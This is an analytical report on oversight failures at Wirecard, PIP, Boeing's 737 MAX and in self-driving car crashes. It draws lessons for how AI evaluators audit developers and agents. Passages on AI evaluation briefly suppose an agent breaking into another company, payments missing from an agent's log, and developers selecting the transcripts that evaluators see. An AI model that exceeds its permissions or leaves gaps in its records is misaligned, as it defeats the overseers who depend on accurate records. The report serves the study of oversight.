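Wirecard claimed to hold €1.9 billion in trust accounts in Asia. Auditors normally check such a balance by asking the bank to confirm it to them directly. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that EY, Wirecard's auditor, did not do this between 2016 and 2018 with OCBC, the Singapore bank that supposedly held up to €1 billion of the money. EY had relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee who was meant to manage the accounts.

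A bank letter that comes through the company being audited is weak evidence that the money exists, because a dishonest company could forge a convincing one. A direct reply from OCBC would have been much harder to fake. Similarly, 200 transcripts are weak evidence if a dishonest developer chose them.

During the audit of the 2019 accounts, two Philippine banks that by then supposedly held the money disowned the documents, and EY refused to sign. On June 18, 2020, Wirecard admitted that the €1.9 billion was missing, and it collapsed a week later. Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard* reports that all the financial records for the accounts were forged, and that about 50,000 shareholders lost €24 billion.

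EY argued that even a very thorough audit may not uncover a fraud in which several parties collude. That is true of some frauds, but writing to a bank is a simple, routine check. Wirecard's managers should bear most of the responsibility for the false accounts, but EY should have to explain why it accepted documents from Wirecard and the trustee as evidence of so much money.

Germany's Auditor Oversight Body (2023) found breaches of professional duty in the audits of Wirecard for 2016 to 2018. It fined the audit firm €500,000 and five auditors between €23,000 and €300,000. It also barred the firm for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, which include listed companies and banks. The law did not let the regulator name the firm, but The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023) identified it as EY. According to Accounting Today's *EY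 Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*, EY could still renew existing contracts. Seven other auditors gave up their licences, which ended the proceedings against them.

The regulator did not decide whether EY had acted intentionally or negligently. The distinction matters for damages because German law at the time capped a negligent auditor's liability to a listed client at €4 million per audit. Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach Rechtsanwälte's *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026), a statement by lawyers for the investors, reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice indicated EY would be liable to shareholders only for intentional harm contrary to public policy. The lawyers think they can prove such harm.

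Wirecard shareholders can still sue EY for breaching its audit duties, but they will have to do so outside the investors' joint test case. A Bavarian court ruled in 2025 that the test case could cover only false information given to the market, and that Wirecard's managers, not EY, had published the accounts with EY's opinion attached. The Federal Court of Justice upheld the ruling, according to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Skandal*.

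Wirecard's insolvency administrator has had more success. In December 2025, the same court ordered EY to give him extensive information and access to its files, heise online's *Wirecard scandal* reported. In 2024, a Munich court also ordered Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, and two other former board members to pay him €140 million plus interest over bad loans. They had ignored their lawyers' advice to carry out a thorough financial check, according to Amann (2024) in *Ex-Wirecard-Chef Braun zu Schadenersatz an Insolvenzverwalter verurteilt*. That judgment was still open to appeal. Braun denies any part in the fraud. The verdict in his criminal trial is planned for January 14, 2027, according to finanzen.at's *Wirecard* (2026).

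### PIP and the ruling in Schmitt

European law requires an outside certifier to approve high-risk medical devices before they go on sale. The manufacturer chooses the certifier, which the law calls a notified body. PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland, which approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and the design of its silicone implants in 2004. From late 2002, PIP filled many implants with a gel that did not match the approved Nusil gel. French inspectors discovered the switch in March 2010.

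Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, for €40,000, arguing that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the wrong gel. The German courts found that TÜV Rheinland had made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, announced all of them in advance, and never inspected PIP's business records. They then sent questions about the certifier's duties to the EU's Court of Justice.

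In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a certifier has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. It has the power to do these things and some freedom to decide when. But once there is evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, the certifier must take all the steps necessary to find out whether its certificate should stand. The judges reasoned that certification would be pointless if a certifier could ignore such evidence.

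Certifiers have a duty to inquire once there is a warning sign. The court also held that certifiers act to protect patients, which the German appeal court had denied, but left each country to decide when a patient can claim damages.

Under the ruling, a certifier does not have to examine the business records until it has evidence of a problem, but the best evidence may be in those records. In June 2017, Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim because the German courts had found no warning signs that should have led TÜV Rheinland to look further.

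### The French judgments

French courts had already disagreed about TÜV Rheinland. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013 and awarded each claimant €3,000. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that in 2015. In 2018, France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned the appeal ruling. According to a summary published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the Aix judges had not properly considered what an examination of PIP's accounts would have shown. The case then went to an appeal court in Paris.

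In February 2021, the Aix court decided a second group of claims the other way, holding TÜV Rheinland responsible. It described its judgment as the first by an appeal court to do so (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021). In May, the Paris court also held TÜV Rheinland responsible, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010 (France Bleu, *Prothèses mammaires PIP : la société TÜV de nouveau condamnée*). Several hundred of the roughly 2,500 claims before it therefore failed.

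The facts behind the Aix judgment appear in the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023). The auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department during visits between 2004 and 2009. PIP bought much less Nusil gel from 2002 and none in 2004, yet it made about 20,000 silicone implants that year, as many as in the previous three years. It deleted purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer records but did not falsify the records of Nusil purchases. The auditors could have noticed the fraud by comparing Nusil purchases with the number of implants made, since both figures were accurate.

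The judges considered this difference an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew auditors were coming. Nusil could also have told TÜV Rheinland how much gel it had delivered, but nobody asked, just as nobody asked OCBC about Wirecard.

TÜV Rheinland argued that the comparison was much harder than it sounds, because auditors would have had to pick out orders for one gel among many raw materials, count the matching implants and allow for old stock. It said this made sense only if there was already a sign of trouble, and that the implants' rupture rate had stayed about average until late 2009. These points are fair for a routine inspection but weaker for 2004, when the manufacturer bought none of the gel and the auditors, by their own account, checked the purchasing department.

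The Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland and a French sister company, which had carried out audits as its subcontractor, had failed in their duties. But it rejected the period for which the Aix court had ordered them to pay. The Aix judges had held them responsible from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the anomaly in November 2004. The remaining issues went to an appeal court in Lyon.

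The correction is sensible because a certifier should not have to pay for harm it could not have prevented, even if the same fraud caused it. Someone who received an implant in 2003 has a strong complaint against PIP but a much weaker one against TÜV Rheinland.

*TÜV Rheinland's Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) emphasises that criminal courts found the company to be a victim of PIP's fraud. This is compatible with the civil rulings, because PIP lied to TÜV Rheinland and TÜV Rheinland also missed a warning sign in records it had checked. In January 2026, nearly sixteen years after French inspectors discovered the gel, the Toulon court ordered the company to pay 371 women final damages of between €6,000 and €47,000, according to the Spanish news agency EFE.

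The French approach could encourage certifiers to look at less, since an overseer is hard to blame for missing an anomaly in records it never opened. It is better to make the important checks compulsory. The European Commission recommended unannounced audits after the scandal, and EU law now requires them at least once every five years. For the highest-risk devices, certifiers must also check, where appropriate, that the amount of material a manufacturer bought matches the number of devices it made.

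An AI evaluator could make a similar comparison. If the bank's payment agent made 10,000 payments but its log listed only 9,700, an evaluator with both figures should ask about the missing 300. If the developer gave the evaluator only the log, the developer should be responsible for the missing payments.

### What AI evaluators lack

Judges can compare EY's work with established audit practice. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standards* include separate standards on inventories, questions to a client's lawyer and management representations. AI evaluators have no comparable standards. Nobody has agreed how many transcripts a careful evaluator should read, or how hard it must try to provoke a bad behaviour before concluding that a model won't do it. This would make it hard for an injured customer to prove that an evaluator was careless, or for a careful evaluator to defend itself.

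AI evaluators also can't count on records surviving. American auditors must keep their working papers for seven years. Wirecard's administrator won access to EY's files more than five years after the collapse, and French judges relied in 2021 on evidence of what PIP had bought in 2004. By contrast, the first message board that OpenAI's agents used lasted less than two months, and a court reviewing METR's conclusions would probably have to get the transcripts from OpenAI. California's ten-year rule will help from 2029, but only with audits of legal compliance.

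Financial auditors and device certifiers can often check a company's records against someone else's. The bank OCBC knew whether it held Wirecard's money, and the supplier Nusil knew how much gel it had sold. When a developer uses a model internally, there may be no outside party with comparable records. A cloud company could confirm how much computing power the developer bought, and an evaluator could compare that with the number of sessions on record. A large discrepancy would suggest that records were missing. But the comparison would not reveal a few missing transcripts, even though a serious incident may appear in only one.

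Auditors and certifiers also check different things from AI evaluators. An auditor mainly checks statements about money a company has already received or spent, and a certifier checks a device that should stay the same until the manufacturer changes it. An AI evaluator often has to predict what a model will do with instructions nobody has tried and tools it does not yet have. EY could have found out whether the €1 billion was at OCBC by sending the bank one letter, but no single document can show that an agent will never break into another company.

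## The Boeing 737 MAX and a regulator that relied on the manufacturer

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, has advantages that EY and TÜV Rheinland lacked. Manufacturers don't choose it or pay it for an approval, and it can require any test it considers necessary for safety. But in March 2017 it approved the Boeing 737 MAX without fully understanding software that later contributed to two crashes. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. Boeing's engineers knew what the software could do, but the FAA depended on Boeing employees for much of its information about it, and some of those employees were acting on the FAA's behalf.

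### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified private individuals. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees who check designs against the FAA's rules and approve them on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays these employees, whom it calls authorized representatives, but in this work they are supposed to represent the FAA.

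The manufacturer submits certification plans, which set out the requirements an aircraft must meet and the documents that will prove it does. The FAA then decides which approvals to keep and which to delegate to the manufacturer's unit. FAA engineers review the documents for the approvals the agency keeps. For the rest, they see the plan and supervise the unit, but depend on its representatives to raise problems. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 plans, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

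The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 employees, World of Aviation reported. They supervised Boeing's unit and handled the approvals the FAA had kept. After the crashes, the FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review the certification. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), concluded that the office may have had too few specialists on the MAX, and that some of its engineers had limited experience of key technical features.

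The representatives also had reasons to keep quiet. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. A manufacturer that modifies an approved design must show that the changed parts and anything they affect meet the rules, but it does not have to reassess the rest. Boeing therefore had an incentive to present a new function as a small addition to an old one.

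### How MCAS became stronger

The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, placed differently on the wing, which affected the aircraft's stability in some conditions. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically moves the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed, in manoeuvres that airline flights rarely involve, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

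Boeing's test pilots later found that the aircraft also handled badly at lower speeds when close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. On March 30, 2016, senior managers approved a version of MCAS that worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as the earlier version could.

That limit applied to each activation, and MCAS could activate repeatedly. On any one flight, it used only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS did so more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one. Boeing had already built a more cautious version for a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors and acted only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the controls.

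### Who knew and who could have asked

| Date | What people at Boeing knew | Who should have passed it on | Who could have asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic" | Boeing's engineers and the four representatives who knew of the result | FAA engineers, by requesting test data on pilots' reaction times |
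| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of an older system, to avoid extra certification work and training | The representative who agreed to the plan | FAA engineers, by asking how MCAS differed from the older system |
| December 2015 | A representative asked whether one faulty sensor could affect MCAS | The representative, when the design stayed the same | FAA engineers reviewing the safety analysis |
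| March 2016 | Senior managers approved the stronger MCAS | Those managers, and the chief technical pilot once he knew | FAA training staff, when Boeing asked to take MCAS out of the manual |
| 2017 and 2018 | Boeing was delivering aircraft on which a warning of disagreement between the two sensors did not work | Boeing, and a representative who knew | FAA inspectors and airlines, by testing the warning |

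No rule specifically required Boeing to share the 2012 simulator result, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. But FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond to such a fault within four seconds, and Boeing's safety case for MCAS depended on a prompt response. Anyone acting for the FAA should have seen that the result mattered. Boeing's engineers repeated the result in several revisions of one internal document between 2015 and 2018.

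Some employees did ask good questions. In June 2016, six months after the question about a single sensor, an adviser to the representatives asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Asking helps only if someone checks the answer, as with Anthropic's first answer to METR about the chain of thought.

The clearest failure to pass on information began on the morning Boeing approved the stronger MCAS. About three hours later, Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the 737, asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The official didn't know about the change and agreed. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it then. He learned of it by November 2016, when he saw MCAS act at low speed in a simulator and told a colleague in a chat message that he had unknowingly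 lied to the regulators. In January 2017 he also asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the list of differences between the MAX and its predecessor. He should have told the FAA about the change in November, and the managers who had approved it could have told the FAA's training staff months earlier.

Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It says it told the FAA several times that MCAS had changed and now worked at low speed, and that FAA staff observed the stronger version during test flights. The committee accepts that Boeing told some people at the FAA, but the staff who watched the test flights did not decide what pilots needed to learn. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that information about MCAS reached "disconnected groups", and that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and some safety documents to describe the change. Like OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack, the FAA had people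 who each knew only part of the relevant information. The FAA was responsible for connecting them, and Boeing for keeping its documents accurate.

The FAA also gave up its best chance to examine MCAS more closely. In 2015 it decided that it would itself approve the safety analysis covering the stabiliser, one of the main documents on MCAS. But in December 2016 it accepted Boeing's latest draft and delegated the approval to the company. The next month it rejected a draft of another safety analysis related to MCAS because of errors, then let Boeing approve the corrected version. It certified the aircraft in March 2017.

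Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training. Some airlines had heard of MCAS before the first crash, but most pilots had not. Their manual didn't describe it, so they could hardly ask about it.

### Between the crashes

The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, which stopped MCAS. The captain logged several warnings but not the step that had saved the aircraft, so the next crew didn't learn about it. He should have recorded it, although he could not have identified MCAS as the cause because he had never heard of it.

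After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines how crews should respond if the stabiliser moved on its own. These instructions did not name MCAS, which Boeing did not describe to airlines until November 10, 2018. In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and relied on the new instructions to reduce the risk. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

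The FAA can fairly say its staff lacked important information before the first crash. That excuse is much weaker for the second crash, because by then the FAA knew what MCAS could do, had estimated the danger itself and could have grounded the aircraft.

### How the inquiries divided the blame

The House committee's Democratic staff accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment" and the FAA of "grossly insufficient oversight". The international reviewers were more restrained, partly because the FAA had asked them to recommend improvements. They found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate.

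*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 report by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, reached a similar conclusion. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, yet the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An FAA draft review had also found gaps in what Boeing provided but no breach of the rules. The MAX was unsafe even though it complied with the rules, and Illinois' compliance audits could likewise find an AI developer compliant when its system is unsafe.

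Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine contributing factors in 2019. They criticised the reliance on a single sensor, the missing information in the manual, the warning that didn't work and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react. They also found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor, that Lion Air's records were incomplete, and that the crew had not managed the emergency effectively.

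Ethiopia's investigators put much more of the blame on MCAS in their 2022 final report. American and French investigators agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but objected that the report gave too little weight to how the crew handled the aircraft. The Americans thought that the crew's use of the trim controls and engine power had contributed to the crash, and that the airline had not prepared its pilots properly.

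The crews' mistakes may well have contributed to the crashes, but they do little to excuse Boeing, whose safety analysis treated pilots as the main protection against a fault in MCAS. Boeing had evidence that a trained test pilot could respond too slowly, and it withheld information that would have helped ordinary pilots recognise the fault. A company that relies on human intervention as a safeguard should have to show that people can intervene in time, and its regulator should ask for the test results.

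### The criminal cases

In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA group that decides what training pilots need. The department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to a settlement. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion: $1.77 billion in compensation to airlines, $500 million for the victims' families, and a criminal penalty of less than $250 million. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors did not find that senior managers had helped the pilots.

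Forkner was the only person to stand trial. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed and that he was a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours. Prosecutors had not proved his guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but the acquittal did not establish that Boeing had told the FAA's training staff what they needed to know. The verdict also shows how hard it is to convict one employee when many others had the same information.

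Later that year, the judge in Boeing's case, Reed O'Connor, ruled that the families were legally victims of Boeing's crime. He found that the 346 people would not have died without the conspiracy, since honest disclosure would have led to better training.

In January 2024, a panel blew off a MAX in flight. Four months later, prosecutors said Boeing had broken the settlement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the deal in December, partly over how the government would choose an independent monitor for the company. In 2025 the Justice Department offered an agreement with no guilty plea and no independent monitor. Boeing would hire a compliance consultant and pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, including another $444.5 million for the families. O'Connor dismissed the case that November. He wrote that the agreement did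 not hold Boeing properly accountable but that he had no authority to refuse. Some of the families challenged his decision.

Boeing paid large sums but has no criminal conviction over the crashes. The managers who approved the stronger MCAS never had to explain to a jury why the FAA's training staff didn't hear about it.

### What the 2020 law requires

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires makers of large passenger aircraft to give the FAA "safety critical information", even about work the FAA has delegated. For any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots, this includes how the system works and how it can fail. It also includes any fault the manufacturer expects to be catastrophic. Manufacturers must report later changes, and flight crew manuals must explain such systems and what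 to do if they fail.

Under these rules, Boeing would have had to report the stronger version of MCAS to the FAA and describe the system in the manual, and it would have struggled to justify withholding the 2012 simulator result. But the fine for knowingly breaking the rules is at most $1 million per violation, no more than the discount Boeing risked owing Southwest on each aircraft.

The law also changed delegation:

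- The FAA must approve each employee who joins a manufacturer's unit and assign advisers who stay in direct contact with them.
- Managers may not interfere with the unit's work.
- The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates approval of a critical design feature, except for routine tasks.
- Employees of aircraft manufacturers gain the whistleblower protection that airline staff already had.

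The FAA has been slow to turn the disclosure duties into detailed regulations. It issued interim policy in 2023 and then a proposed regulation, *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024). In March 2026, more than five years after the law passed, it issued another notice, *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2026). The legal duties don't depend on these documents, but manufacturers and FAA engineers need to know what counts as a sufficient report.

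### Boeing's delegated powers since the crashes

The FAA kept Boeing's unit but limited its authority. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. That year it also renewed Boeing's wider authority for three years instead of the usual five. In 2024, an expert panel required by the 2020 law reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit to make interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

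The panel that blew off in January 2024 was missing the bolts that should have held it in place. Accident investigators asked Boeing who had last removed the panel, and Boeing could not find a record of the work. A duty to disclose does little to help overseers when the company has no record to hand over. After the blowout, the FAA limited how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build.

In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authority for another three years. That September it began letting Boeing issue final certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft again. Boeing and FAA inspectors alternate weeks, which lets the FAA compare their findings. But these certificates confirm only that each aircraft matches its approved design, so inspecting every MAX in 2017 would not have revealed that the design of MCAS was dangerous. In 2021 the DOT Office of Inspector General was not sure that the FAA's oversight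 of the Boeing unit's wider work could identify the next serious risk.

### The case for delegation

The best argument for delegation is that the FAA could not do all the work itself. Dan Elwell, then its acting head, told the Senate in 2019 that doing so would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Manufacturers also understand their own aircraft better than any regulator can. The international reviewers pointed out that most aviation authorities delegate, and concluded that even extensive delegation does not in itself make flying less safe if the regulator stays closely involved. Only one passenger had died in an accident on an American airline in the ten years before Elwell testified.

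But a lack of staff does not explain why the FAA chose to delegate the main documents on MCAS. A regulator with few engineers should use them where a mistake would be most dangerous and the manufacturer has most to gain from playing down the risk. On the MAX, those areas were functions that could override the pilots, late changes that made such functions stronger, and claims that pilots would correct any fault. The FAA decided what to examine partly from Boeing's own descriptions, which presented MCAS as a minor addition. An outside overseer of an AI system has much the same problem when the developer picks which transcripts it reviews.

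Random checks would help but would not be enough. If the FAA had picked 10 of the 79 delegated plans at random to examine in full, any given plan would have had only about a 13% chance of being examined. Having the FAA run more of the tests would not solve the problem either if the manufacturer can influence them. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that even after the crashes, Boeing inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots responded to an MCAS failure.

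The FAA also needed to know when its earlier conclusions no longer applied. Brundage and colleagues propose that every AI audit state the assumptions behind its findings, and that a finding lapse automatically when one of its assumptions stops being true. Under this rule, the FAA's conclusions about the 0.6-degree version of MCAS would have lapsed when Boeing approved the 2.5-degree version. Boeing would then have had to go back to every FAA office that had relied on the old figure, including the one that decided pilot training. Similarly, an AI developer that gives an agent wider permissions after an evaluation should have to go back to every overseer who relied on that evaluation.

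## Self-driving cars, their human monitors and their regulators

Boeing treated airline pilots as the main protection against a fault in MCAS but left the system out of their manual. Companies that develop self-driving cars also rely on people to correct the software's mistakes, and those people usually know much less about the software than the companies do. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while the woman assigned to watch the road was looking down. A year later, a Tesla using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs the driver's constant attention, killed Naibel Benavides Leon in Florida. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and in that case it was regulators who lacked information.

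### What Uber's software registered in Tempe

Rafaela Vasquez was alone in the car, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

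| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then switching between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
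| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it ignored where she had been before, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber also had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company knew that they did. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers.

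Uber's rules for emergency braking made the problem worse. If avoiding a crash required braking harder than 0.71 g, the software waited one second in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator at the start of that second. After the wait, the car braked hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, although braking hard would have made the impact less severe. In Tempe, the alert came when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

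Uber switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking system whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

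### What Vasquez could know

A tablet in the car showed Vasquez the route and the car's movement. Nothing warned her that the software kept reclassifying something ahead, or that it had begun to hold back braking. The fire service in the European example had a similarly limited view, seeing only that a crew had arrived late.

But Vasquez could have seen Herzberg without knowing anything about the software. The street was lit and nothing blocked her view. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash. Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds without a break.

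Her accounts of what she was looking at have changed. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its data showed no input from her in the last 19 minutes. Records from a streaming service showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said at her 2023 sentencing that the programme was on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a messaging app for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. If so, she still wasn't watching the road, but Uber's own messages may have helped to distract her.

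### One prosecution

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Arizona had not required developers to submit a safety plan before testing on public roads, so its officials had no plan to question.

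The NTSB investigates causes and doesn't assign blame, and American law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Even so, Visual Expert, a website about human perception and accidents, criticises its choice of probable cause, arguing that it contradicts the NTSB's own analysis, which emphasised how badly people supervise automated cars. The criticism is partly fair. The NTSB wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, yet made one human's failure to do so the probable cause. But it based that finding on a long period of distraction, which is much harder to excuse than a momentary lapse.

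Prosecutors did not divide responsibility in this way. Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney, reviewed the case because prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had previously worked with Uber. In a letter to them, Polk (2019) found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but did not explain why. She also doubted that the video of the collision accurately showed what happened, and asked for an expert to establish what the person in the driver's seat should have seen. NTSB investigators who visited the road at night found that visibility was considerably better than it appeared in the video.

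Uber settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019), and ended its testing in Arizona. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on September 15, 2020, the date given in *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez's only job had been to keep her eyes on the road.

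### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person operating an automated system can absorb blame the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, people hold the nearest human responsible even if that human had little control. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

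One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it had too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, and the instrument the operators used instead misled them. Early headlines blamed human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she thinks the focus on them hid the decisions of designers, managers and regulators.

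Elish also discusses a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could only have learned of the malfunction from patients who felt pain. By the time the accidents became widely known, investigators had spent months on the case and traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that a moral crumple zone is more likely to form immediately after a highly publicised accident. She also contrasts the Therac-25, which failed to work as designed, with systems that worked as intended but still contributed to a disaster.

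The Tempe crash fits much of this description. Television stations repeatedly showed video of Vasquez looking down. Within days, the Tempe police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault but did not rule out charges against her. Uber's software held back the brakes, as designed. Vasquez was the only person prosecuted, although she had not chosen the braking rules, switched off Volvo's system or decided that one operator was enough.

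The case fits the idea of a moral crumple zone less well when it comes to control, because Vasquez probably had time to prevent the crash, and she chose to look away. Uber's policy banned phones, and the company had fired nine operators for breaking it. Blaming Vasquez would have been a clear example of a moral crumple zone if she had been watching the road and the software had suddenly swerved at Herzberg half a second before impact.

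Those dismissals also weaken Uber's position. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company found 18 operators who had violated the phone policy, even though it checked videos infrequently and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. It had good reason to suspect there were more. Yet in autumn 2017 it stopped putting a second operator in each car, which let it run more test cars. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash.

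Uber could have checked cheaply. If Vasquez looked down 34% of the time on earlier trips too, ten random moments from one of those trips would have included at least one such glance with a probability of

1 − 0.66^10 ≈ 0.98

or about 98%. One glance would prove little, but a supervisor would expect to find three or four. Nobody knows whether her earlier trips were similar. Uber had the recordings that could have answered the question.

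Vasquez deserved a substantial share of the blame, so the crash is not a pure example of a moral crumple zone. The idea describes the punishment better than the cause of the crash. Uber's managers were responsible for relying on a person to do something people do badly, and for not using their cameras to find out how badly she was doing it, but no criminal court examined those decisions.

### How the Benavides jury divided fault

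On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Benavides and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died, and he was badly injured.

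Tesla blamed McGee, who had also been pressing the accelerator. Blaming the driver had worked in an earlier trial over a fatal crash, in which the driver had been drinking. But neither Benavides nor Angulo had been driving or had agreed to rely on Autopilot. The judge let their main claims about defects in Autopilot go to a jury, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

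In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette University Law School (2025) reported. It put the total compensation for both victims at $129 million. Tesla's share was

$129 million × 0.33 ≈ $42.6 million

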